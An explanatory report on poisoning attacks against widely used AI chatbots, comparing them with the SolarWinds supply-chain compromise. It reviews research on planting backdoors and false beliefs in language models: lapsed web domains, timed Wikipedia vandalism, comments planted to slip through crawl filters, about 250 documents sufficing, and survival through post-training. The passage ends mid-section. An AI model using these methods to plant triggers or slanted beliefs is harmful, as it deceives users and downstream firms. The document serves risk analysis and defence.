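# Poisoning attacks on widely used AI chatbots and their systemic consequences

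## What a poisoning attack on a chatbot would be

A poisoning attack on an AI chatbot is an attempt to control what the chatbot tells people by corrupting the data from which its model learns. Poisoning attacks predate chatbots. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terms published by the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the first examples to attacks on computer-worm detection in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008. An attack on a chatbot could affect more people because a fairly small number of companies train the large models and many other firms build products on them. Someone who corrupts one of these models might reach the customers of every firm that uses it. People therefore often compare the scenario with the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, in which one infected software update reached thousands of organisations.

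In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model on data that an attacker has partly corrupted, then sells access to it. A bank uses the model for its help desk, an online shop uses it to answer customers, and thousands of smaller firms have it inside software they bought from someone else. The chatbot still drafts letters and explains mortgages well, and it passes its maker's pre-release tests. But when a customer asks whether a message that appears to come from one particular payment service is genuine, the chatbot says yes even when it is forged. Each firm receives a few odd complaints, too few to reveal a pattern.

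### How a chatbot is made and served

A chatbot is built on a model, whose weights are the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Building a usable product around them takes several stages, sometimes at different companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by an international group of experts, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describe those stages in much the same order.

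Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, gathered mostly from the web, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights after each mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for efficient training. Nobody can read that much text, and it has to come from a very wide range of sources, so anyone who can publish on the web can try to get material into the training data, including people who post on other people's sites and people who buy a web domain that appears on a published list of training sources. Employees who collect and filter the text could alter it directly.

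The pretrained model continues text fluently, but post-training is what makes it an assistant. People write examples of good answers for the model to imitate, or compare several answers so that the developer can reward the kind they prefer, and the model learns to refuse harmful requests. These datasets are much smaller than the pretraining data and come from fewer people, so a dishonest contractor can influence the model more directly than a website owner can. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) lists infiltrated contractors as a possible route, but notes that researchers have studied its feasibility less than that of the web route. Developers also train on synthetic (software-generated) text, so a fault in the generating model could carry over. A firm that licenses the finished model may train it further on its own documents, so anyone who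 can edit those documents could also poison the model.

After training, the weights stay fixed until the next update. Each conversation begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions written by the provider or the firm behind the product. These might be to act as a concise financial assistant. An employee or intruder who can edit the prompt can immediately change the chatbot's behaviour for every user of that product, without retraining the model.

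Many chatbots also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the web or a firm's own files and adds what it finds to the text the model processes before answering. Anyone who controls a retrieved page therefore controls part of the model's input. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the underlying weakness to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, which means the model can follow a sentence on a web page as an instruction.

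Connected tools let the model run code, send email or query a database, and the results come back as new input. A tool's maker, or someone who has taken over the software package that contains it, could falsify those results or change what the tool does.

Hosting is the last step. Some providers keep the weights on servers they own or rent and let customers send requests over the internet; others publish the weights for download. An administrator at the provider or the cloud company, or an intruder with the same privileges, could replace the weights or alter the software that loads them. If a model is downloadable, a stranger can upload a doctored copy for others to download.

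How far a poisoning attack spreads depends on whether it corrupts the model or the product around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Another company's customer-service bot may run on the same model within a quite different system. Corrupted weights would reach every product that uses them, whereas a corrupted system prompt would stay in one product.

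Firms at the end of the AI supply chain see little of it. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), the innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's cyber security centre (GCSCC) surveyed workshop participants, 78% of whom said their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of the data, models, software and services behind its AI products. Only 18 people from 13 organisations answered, but the finding fits the way firms buy these services, since a customer who rents a model over the internet gets its answers but very little information about what is behind them.

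### Poisoning, tampering and their neighbours

Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from to change its behaviour in the way the attacker wants. It differs from tampering, which means altering a finished model, its instructions, or the software or hardware that runs it.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, 2025) notes that terms are inconsistent across the literature. The review counts modification of any part of the training process as poisoning, while Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" for cases where an attacker takes control of the model's weights. A narrower sense that excludes direct tampering with the weights is more useful for judging risk, because the two attacks require different access. An attacker may need only a website to poison a model, but tampering requires a way into somebody's systems or a victim who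 installs a doctored copy.

Either can leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a topic or a date. The attacker would want one that rarely comes up in ordinary use, since a common one would soon reveal the backdoor. Many poisoning attacks involve no backdoor. An attacker might try to make a model worse at everything, or to slant what it tells everybody about one company.

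In prompt injection, the attacker puts hostile text where the chatbot will read it during use, such as a web page or an email, without changing the model's weights. In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and gets the model to break its rules, usually to obtain something the provider meant to withhold. A user harmed by a poisoned chatbot, by contrast, may have asked an ordinary question. These attacks can be combined. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning training data so that a planted phrase works as a universal jailbreak.

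A chatbot can give wrong answers without being attacked. Air Canada paid damages to a passenger after its chatbot gave out incorrect information, and ordinary error is enough to explain that case. A poisoned answer and a mistaken one may look identical to the customer, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of an attack until someone traces its cause. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats methods for tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples as an open research topic. An outage is much easier to recognise because the chatbot stops answering.

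### One false web page, this year and next

Early in 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published a single page on his own website falsely claiming that he was a champion hot-dog eater. Futurism reported that Google's AI and ChatGPT repeated the claim but Anthropic's Claude did not. When some answers noted that the page might be a joke, Germain added a line saying that it was not satire, which seemed to work.

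Companies have a commercial reason to do the same. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain described a study of ChatGPT's answers when people ask for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first.

The security writer Bruce Schneier titled his post on the episode *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). Strictly, that name is wrong, because the chatbots had looked the page up and had not learned from it. If Germain takes the page down, the claim should fade from the answers as search results catch up. Vassilev and colleagues would treat such a case as indirect prompt injection, a category in which they include even "knowledge base poisoning", the planting of documents in a collection that a chatbot searches. Plexal and GCSCC instead list poisoned retrieval data among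 backdoor attacks. The NIST category covers the boast about hot dogs, even though it contains no instruction, because the category includes attacks that make a chatbot respond with information of the attacker's choosing. With or without an instruction, the remedy is to remove the page or stop retrieving it.

If a developer's crawler copies the page for next year's model, the text still has to survive extraction and filtering, which *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) sets out to measure. There may also be too little text to affect the model, although *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in experiments. If the model learns the claim, the page has poisoned it. Deleting the page no longer helps, because the claim is in the model's weights, and removing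 it may require retraining. The chatbot could also repeat the claim with web search off, giving the reader no link to check.

The same text on a web page can be an injection when a chatbot looks it up and poisoning when a later model is trained on it. Germain set out to fool chatbots that looked up his page, so one could argue that any later effect on training would be accidental. That effect would not be a backdoor either, because anyone who asked about the subject could get the false claim.

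### The vendor as a single point of failure

The insurance industry took up the scenario from the side of the losses. Guy Carpenter is a reinsurance broker, a firm that arranges insurance for insurers, and its trade worries about accumulation: many claims arising from one event. In August 2024 it published *Artificial Intelligence: A multi-pronged driver of cyber aggregation risk* ("aggregation" is another word for accumulation), written with the Cyber Risk Intelligence Center of its parent company, Marsh McLennan. The paper describes four ways in which AI could tie losses together:

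- Firms come to depend on the same AI vendors.
- Chatbots and similar products give attackers a new place to attack.
- Training gathers sensitive data into large stores.
- Security teams hand AI tools the power to shut systems down.

Shared vendors matter most for poisoning. Guy Carpenter argued that a vendor becomes "a single point of failure for all customers using their AI models", whether customers run the model inside their own networks or send requests to the vendor's servers. The failure could be an outage, a compromise or both. But the risks differ between the two arrangements. If an intruder altered the vendor's servers, a firm that already had its own copy would be unaffected, at least until the next update, though it would still be exposed to any backdoor that was in the weights when the copy arrived.

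The paper cites as evidence several ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024, an attack in December 2022 on the machine-learning library PyTorch that led to at least 2,300 malicious downloads, and the discovery of more than 100 malicious models on the public repository Hugging Face. These incidents show that many users share the same suppliers and that attackers do get into the supply chain. In none of them did a widely used chatbot give corrupted answers to the customers of many firms. The paper comes closer to that danger when it notes, in a separate passage on wrong answers, that an AI product can cause substantial losses even when its code works and is secure. It does not estimate how likely a shared compromise is or what one would cost, and it advises insurers to start by asking clients how they build, deploy and test their AI.

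Guy Carpenter's *Outlook on AI-Driven Systemic Risks and Opportunities* (2024) repeated the point about vendors, and its *Assessing the Current Landscape in AI Risk Quantification* (2026) said more cautiously that AI "may create new single points of failure". Members of its cyber analytics centre were more reserved at a Casualty Actuarial Society meeting. According to the society's report, *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, one thesis of their session was that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that usually matters in catastrophe modelling, though it is likely to make cyber events more frequent and severe.

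### The argument in five premises

A shared vendor is only one part of the scenario. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Access: an attacker gets corrupt material into the training data, the model or the software around it.
2. Effect: the material changes the chatbot's behaviour in the way the attacker intended.
3. Concealment: the change passes the tests before release and then stays unnoticed in use for long enough to matter.
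4. Harm: people or firms act on the corrupted answers, or software does so for them, and suffer a loss.
5. Correlation: the losses fall on many firms together, because they rely on the same corrupted component.

The scenario requires all five conditions. Germain's page had access and an effect of sorts, but it harmed nobody. If concealment fails before release, the developer discovers the attack, which is embarrassing and delays the product. If only correlation fails, one firm suffers losses and its insurer pays an ordinary claim.

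The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the chance of access, multiplied by the chance of effect given access, and so on down the list. Five steps with a 50% chance each would give about 3%. That figure is only an illustration, and it applies to a single attempt. An attacker who can plant text easily may try many times.

The premises are also hard to satisfy together. A very rare trigger helps a backdoor get through testing, but fewer customers will ever set it off. A common one reaches more people at more firms, so more of them could notice that something is wrong. To achieve the full scenario, an attacker would need a trigger rare enough for testers to miss but common enough to do damage across many firms before anyone connected the incidents.

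## The SolarWinds compromise and how far the comparison holds

The attackers who compromised SolarWinds faced a similar trade-off. Their malware reached thousands of networks, but each network they entered gave someone another chance to notice them, and they entered very few. Warnings about AI suppliers can easily mention the malware's reach and leave out how few networks the attackers entered. TDWI's *AI Supply Chain Attacks* (2026), for example, cites the thousands of breached organisations and argues that most firms have yet to examine their AI suppliers as rigorously as their software suppliers.

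### From break-in to discovery

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors and manages computer networks. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, dates the break-in to January 2019 at the earliest. The US government later blamed Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. How the intruders got in remains unclear, though SolarWinds narrowed the possibilities to an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or tricking an employee. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (January 2021) gave a first timeline that began in September 2019. About four months later, the company reported evidence that the intruders had been in its email and software development systems for at least nine months before October 2019.

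That October, the intruders added harmless code to Orion to check that it would reach the finished product. Kevin Mandia, chief executive of the security company FireEye, described the test to the Senate Intelligence Committee in February 2021 (*Open Hearing*, 2022).

The real operation began in February 2020, with an implant that worked during the build, the step in which a company turns its programmers' source code into the program that customers run. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security company that helped SolarWinds investigate, reports that the implant checked every second whether a build of Orion had started. If one had, the implant swapped a single source file for a doctored version and put the original back afterwards. It first confirmed that the file was the version the attackers expected, to avoid a failed build, which would have led SolarWinds' programmers to look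 for the cause. The company's store of source code stayed clean, so a programmer reviewing it would have found nothing wrong.

SolarWinds signed the finished file on 24 March 2020, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). A digital signature lets customers check that a file comes from the named company and that nobody has changed it since signing. This file passed both checks because the intruders had made their change before SolarWinds signed it. Customers could download it in several Orion updates between late March and early June. In June, the intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' systems.

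Investigators named the planted code Sunburst. It did nothing for about two weeks after it arrived on a customer's server. Then it checked the machine for security tools and began sending messages that resembled Orion's ordinary traffic. The first messages contained an encoded name for the customer's network, which probably let the attackers pick out the organisations that interested them. Mandia testified that, at those organisations, the attackers stole login credentials, signed in as employees, and targeted the email and documents of particular people.

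FireEye was one of the organisations they picked. It began investigating an intrusion in November 2020 and assigned almost 100 people to the work. The earliest trace led to a server running Orion. With no other leads left, the investigators decompiled the update, converting the finished program back into instructions a specialist can read. Mandia called the update "the last place you'd look for an intrusion". It contained 18,000 files, and the team had more than a million lines of low-level code to search before it found the implant.

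SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December 2020, almost nine months after the signing, and FireEye published its findings the next day. Fortune reported that no US intelligence or cyber agency had detected the attack before then. SolarWinds later searched its support records and found two earlier customer reports that may have been connected with Sunburst. It had investigated one of them with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them had found the cause.

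### Counting the victims and the cost

The figure of 18,000 comes from SolarWinds' download records. The company later complained that news reports had treated it as the number of organisations hacked. Some customers who downloaded the update never installed it. Others installed it on servers without internet access, where Sunburst could not contact its operators. From a sample of network records, SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 100 customers had servers that communicated with the attackers.

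Other counts are of similar size. Microsoft had identified about 60 victims by the time of the Senate hearing. *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021) reported a White House count of at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The totals may differ because SolarWinds counted only customers hacked through Sunburst, while investigators had also found victims that did not use its software. Even so, the larger number continued to appear. *Systemic Threat Landscape* (Banham, 2023), an article for insurance brokers, said the hackers had infiltrated the networks of 20,000 companies and agencies.

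Estimates of the cost differ far more. Bitsight's *The Financial Impact of SolarWinds*, produced with the risk-modelling firm Kovrr in January 2021, put insured losses at $90 million, including incident response and forensic work. Bloomberg Law's *Insurers’ Bill for SolarWinds Hack Estimated at Just $90 Million* (2021) compared this with more than $3 billion for the NotPetya attack of 2017, and noted that many of the victims were federal agencies, which typically do not buy such insurance. In the same week, CQ Roll Call's *Cleaning up SolarWinds hack may cost as much as $100 billion* (2021) suggested that businesses and agencies could spend more than $100 billion on containing and repairing the damage. The second estimate covers all spending rather than just insurance claims, but a thousandfold gap also suggests that nobody could estimate the total reliably a month after the discovery.

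Later figures did not settle how much the attack cost. SolarWinds had spent $3.5 million by 31 December 2020, according to *SolarWinds' News Timeline* (2021), but that covers less than three weeks. IronNet's *2021 Cybersecurity Impact Report* (2021), a survey by a security vendor, found that the attack had cost respondents' companies an average of 11% of annual revenue. Tech Newsday's *70% of Companies Were Affected by the SolarWinds Attack* (2021) puts this at about $12 million per company and says the survey covered 473 IT decision-makers in the US, the UK and Singapore, only 15% of whom reported no impact. These answers are hard to explain when only about 100 companies were hacked. A $12 million loss for each of the 18,000 customers would total $216 billion, yet hardly any of them had an intruder. Respondents may have included the cost of checking and replacing software, or they may have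 guessed. The $90 million estimate has a clearer basis, because Bitsight and Kovrr derived it mostly from claims in earlier incidents, but it leaves out whatever the uninsured agencies spent.

### What carries over to a chatbot

Orion's customers installed the corrupted update because security experts tell everybody to install updates. At the Senate hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the world's system of software updates to a public health service. A firm that rents a chatbot trusts its provider in much the same way, and can inspect even less of what it gets.

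Signing a model's weights would not help much against poisoning either. Customers could check that nobody had swapped the file in transit, but the signature would be valid whether or not the training data was clean. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments and compares the results, so that an intruder would have to corrupt all three. A provider could use the same method against tampering, but it would do little against poisoning, because a second model trained on the same data would probably be poisoned too.

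Hosted chatbots are also distributed centrally, and their updates reach customers, if anything, more directly than Orion's did. According to FireEye, administrators downloaded the Orion update from SolarWinds' website and installed it themselves, though it is often described as automatic. Some customers therefore escaped because they never got round to installing it. When a provider replaces the model behind a hosted service, customers' next requests go to the new model without their installing anything, unless the provider lets them stay on an older version.

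Downloadable models spread more like Orion did, one copy at a time. Hugging Face hosts over 2.5 million public models, according to a 2026 commentary published by RUSI, a British defence and security institute. That figure shows how many models firms can choose from, but not how many firms use the same one.

The SolarWinds attackers' selectiveness also has a close counterpart in AI. Researchers at Mithril Security altered the open model GPT-J to give false historical information and uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name PoisonGPT. According to SC Media, the model passed benchmarks and answered normally in most contexts, producing the falsehoods only in response to specific prompts. The researchers tampered with the model itself, but an attacker who planted a trigger through training data would be aiming for the same result.

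Selecting victims would work differently, however. Sunburst sent information back to its operators, so they could choose among their victims after the update had gone out. A poisoned model sends the attacker nothing, so the attacker has to choose a trigger before training, without knowing which firms will use the model or which of their customers will happen to set it off. A delay is also harder to arrange. Sunburst could compare its file's date with the computer's clock, but a model can respond to a date only if one appears in the text it processes. The chatbot attacker does have one advantage, because anyone can open an account and test the trigger.

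The comparison holds only partly for late discovery. FireEye found Sunburst by tracing the intruders' activity through its own network. Bad advice from a chatbot leaves no stolen passwords or strange logins to trace, so investigators would probably have to start from complaints, and SolarWinds' two support cases are a discouraging precedent for that. However, a corrupted answer is visible to the user, as Sunburst was not, and a user who knows the subject well may spot the error at once.

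### What does not carry over

SolarWinds had fixes for Sunburst ready within about 72 hours, but each customer had to apply them, and patching Orion did not shut out intruders who had already stolen credentials. FireEye observed that the attackers routinely deleted their malware once they could log in by legitimate means. More than a year after the discovery, GAO still warned that the attackers might have undetected access.

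Defenders could disable Sunburst centrally, because it contacted a particular internet domain for instructions and certain replies made it shut down for good. Within days of the disclosure, Krebs on Security (2020) reported that control of the domain seemed to have changed hands, and Vumetric's *SolarWinds releases known attack timeline* (2020) relayed confirmation that the main controller was out of action. Shutting down the malware could not lock out attackers who had found another way in.

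Unlike SolarWinds, the provider of a hosted chatbot could switch every customer back to an earlier model in one step, without asking anyone to install anything. This large difference should shorten an attack considerably once somebody has identified it. However, the provider cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded or undo a payment that a customer made on bad advice. It also needs a clean earlier model, and developers may reuse much of the same data from one model to the next, so the older model could have been trained on the same poisoned data. IBM's *How cyber criminals are compromising AI software supply chains* warns that a developer with compromised training data may have to start the whole process from scratch.

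Identifying the affected models would be harder than identifying the affected versions of SolarWinds' Orion software. FireEye's search took thousands of hours, but specialists were eventually able to read the implant's code line by line. SolarWinds could then list the affected versions and check its more than 70 other products for the same code. A model's weights contain no readable instructions for the bad behaviour, which is one reason backdoors in models are difficult to find. A provider that had confirmed one corrupted answer might still not know what other bad behaviour the model had learned, or whether earlier versions were also affected.

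The word "backdoor" also means different things in the two cases. GAO and FireEye apply it to Sunburst in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer, which let the attackers run programs, delete files and restart machines on a customer's network. A backdoor in a model doesn't give the attacker that kind of access. If a poisoned chatbot tells a clerk that a forged invoice is genuine, the attacker gains nothing until the clerk pays it.

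AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, weaken this objection. If the model can send the payment or run a command itself, its corrupted output may be enough to cause harm. Even so, the attacker can do only what the firm has allowed the agent to do, and must have planned for it in advance.

An attacker who poisons training data also has less control over the result than the SolarWinds attackers had. CrowdStrike describes an implant that replaced one known file with another whose contents the attackers had written, and they knew from their October 2019 test that the method worked. Code inserted in this way does the same thing on every machine that meets its conditions. Someone who plants documents on the web cannot be sure of the effect, because the documents may be filtered out, and later training may weaken whatever the model learns from them. The attacker can test the method on a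 smaller model, but cannot see how it affected the real one until that model is released.

### Reach without destruction

The SolarWinds operation had a wide reach but caused little documented direct damage. GAO says its primary purpose was espionage, but that the attackers could have carried out "far more destructive operations". Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate hearing, made the same point, and Banham quotes the insurer Chubb as saying that the economic consequences "could have easily multiplied" had the aim been to steal or destroy critical data. Bitsight and Kovrr concluded that insurers narrowly avoided a catastrophe, defined partly as an economic loss above $200 million, because the attackers concentrated on keeping their access and collecting information.

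One reason for the restraint is that spies want to stay hidden, and destroying a network would expose them. Another is probably the labour involved. Smith testified that Microsoft's analysts thought at least 1,000 skilled engineers had worked on the operation, and Senator Marco Rubio noted that the attackers set up separate infrastructure for each victim. They could hardly have done the same for 18,000 organisations. A cruder attack would have taken less work, since Sunburst could already delete files, but nobody knows how many networks it would have disabled. The senators' warnings about what might have happened are reasonable, but no such attack took place.

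A poisoned chatbot would not need this labour. Once the model has learned the behaviour, it gives the bad answer to everyone who sets off the trigger, so wide reach could lead to harm with less effort than it did with Orion. But the SolarWinds attackers could choose to do something worse later, while someone who has poisoned a model cannot, because there is no channel for new orders. The attacker has to build any intended harm into the training data from the start, and it has to work on users the attacker does not know.

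A widespread compromise imposes some costs even where the attacker does nothing further. Thousands of organisations had to find out whether they were among the hundred that the attacker went on to exploit, and response and investigation made up much of the cost that Bitsight and Kovrr counted. Firms that had used a poisoned model would similarly have to check old answers to see which were wrong and who had relied on them. GAO found that federal agencies had preserved differing amounts of data, which limited the evidence available to investigators. A firm that does not keep its chatbot's answers would have nothing to check. These costs would fall on many firms at once, but on the SolarWinds evidence they need not add up to a catastrophe.

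The comparison therefore works best for tampering. An intruder who alters a provider's servers, or a software package that many AI products share, does nearly what the SolarWinds attackers did. SiliconANGLE (2026) reasonably compares SolarWinds to the recent compromise of LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call language models. For poisoned training data, SolarWinds is good evidence that a trusted supplier can pass something harmful to thousands of customers and not know it for months. However, it does not show whether the poison would work as intended, and it does not support the idea that losses grow in proportion to the number of customers reached.

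## Corrupting the training data

Unlike the SolarWinds attackers, someone who poisons training data can't be sure that the text will reach the model, or that the model will learn the intended lesson from it. At first, researchers mostly studied the second problem. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted that a very large literature assumed an attacker could change the data, and asked whether an outsider really could.

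### Getting text into a training set

Their first method used lapsed web domains. The maintainers of many large collections of captioned images publish only a list of web addresses, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive and could breach privacy or copyright. Anyone training on the collection downloads each image from the domain's current owner. Owners sometimes stop paying for a domain, and a stranger can then buy it and replace the images. Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections with hundreds of millions of images each.

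Researchers bought six domains from each image collection they were monitoring and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on the result. The attack made the model mislabel the targeted image 60% of the time.

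Chatbots learn mainly from text, so the second route matters more here. Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to copy its live site and offers regular snapshots instead. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken during those minutes keeps the bad version permanently. The team estimated from past editing records that an attacker who timed the edits well could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They did not edit any articles, and they expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker below these figures.

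The effect of such edits depends on how heavily a developer relies on Wikipedia. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) calculated that the edits could poison up to 0.27% of the data for OLMo, an open model, because Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3, a newer dataset. The same edits would reach about 0.004% of the dataset's documents.

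After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem with lapsed domains, six of the image collections began to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Strict checking can also reject harmless images. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their originals, probably because the owners of the rest had resized or re-encoded them. Three collections that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the team suggested making snapshots in random order, or delaying each one by a day so that it could include editors' corrections. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness in the snapshots.

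Like a signature on a model's weights, a hash is no help if the content was false from the start, and crawls of the open web have no trusted original to compare with. Victoria Graf and her co-authors on the computational propaganda paper therefore estimated how often a comment posted under somebody else's article would end up in a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then swapped real comments in stored pages for planted ones and ran the pages through the software that the developers of an open model use to extract and filter text. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters. The chance for a random page is therefore

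0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset. But most of the failures are on pages with no comment section, which an attacker would skip. On pages that have one, the success rate is about 4%, so 250 documents would take roughly 6,300 comments. Moderators would delete some of these, but the simulation could not measure how many because Graf and colleagues never posted anything on a live site. They also found that automatically placed adverts cannot be used for poisoning, because the adverts' text does not appear in the plain text that crawlers save.

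### The 250-document experiments

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich released in October 2025. Alexandra Souly and her colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

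The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model learns to follow instructions.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text and high when the text looks random. They gave each model 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text was visibly degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger increased perplexity by more than 200. The larger models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet they learned the backdoor after a similar number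 of poisoned documents.

Because gibberish is a crude result, the team also tried to make a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from the halfway point of its original training, using data that was between 0.1% and 5% poison. Again, the number of poisoned examples predicted success much better than their share of the data did.

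The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests followed by a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, the German backdoor succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, over the same range of clean data.

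Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the German backdoor's success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which would make a backdoor last longest. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

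### Why a count differs from a percentage

Earlier experiments usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%. That assumption makes large models look safer, because the attacker would have to write more text as the training set grows. Souly's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The table compares poisoning a fixed share of the data with poisoning a fixed number of documents.

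| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

In the experiments, larger models did not take more documents to poison. If the poisoned share of the training data were what mattered, the largest model would have required about 22 times as many as the smallest. For a training set of 11 trillion tokens, the estimate mentioned earlier for a model with 520 billion weights, poisoning 0.1% of the data would take about 6.5 million documents. If the number needed stays constant, 250 would still be enough. Bigger training sets would then help the attacker, because they draw on more websites where someone could plant text.

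We don't know whether the count stays constant up to 11 trillion tokens, which is about 42 times the largest training set in the experiments. It might, because larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. A second reason is probably that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to contradict what the model has learned about the trigger. This second reason would not apply to a false claim about a common subject, because the clean text would contain many true statements that contradict the claim.

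### What survives post-training

Souly's main results come from models that had only been through pretraining, and nobody uses a chatbot in that state. Zhang and colleagues had already followed poison through to the finished assistant. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, with poison making up 0.1%, and then used clean data to make them helpful and safe. They tested four attacks:

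- Producing gibberish after a trigger survived post-training, with success rates of up to 100%. It also survived when the team cut the poison to 0.001%.
- Repeating the text of a private prompt after a trigger survived, and worked better in larger models.
- Preferring one product, or stating a false fact, survived. This attack had no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject.
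- Answering harmful requests after a trigger did not survive. The trigger still changed the models' answers, but often into incoherent text.

The third attack is the most relevant to a chatbot that misleads its customers. However, the team measured it by checking which of two prepared answers a model assigned the higher probability. This shows a bias, but not how often users would have seen the false answer.

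The failure of the fourth attack makes sense, because safety training consists largely of practice in refusing harmful requests, which directly counters the planted behaviour. It does much less to change a model's view of which of two printers is more reliable. The result still surprised the researchers somewhat, because backdoors planted by fine-tuning had survived safety training in the earlier Sleeper Agents experiments.

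Medical misinformation is a more serious test of planted beliefs. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with false claims about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles, which cost about $5 to generate. Harmful content in the model's answers rose by a modest 4.8%, without needing a trigger, while its scores on standard medical tests stayed about the same as those of a clean model.

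Other experiments suggest that the right kind of post-training can remove a backdoor almost completely. Souly and colleagues trained the models that had the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 cut it to nearly zero in Pythia. However, the team knew exactly which behaviour to correct. A provider that did not know its model labelled forged messages from one payment company as genuine would have no reason to write training examples about that company.

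In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning by poisoning 90 examples, or 2% of those that teach a model to refuse. The model then complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. A later round of clean training on preferred answers switched off the backdoor. This correction was less specific than the previous one because it used ordinary safety data, but it again dealt with the kind of request the attacker was trying to exploit.

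#### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

Two experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results on this question. Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before post-training, the bias was about equally strong at every size. After clean instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40% of it, while the model with 709 million weights kept less than 15%.

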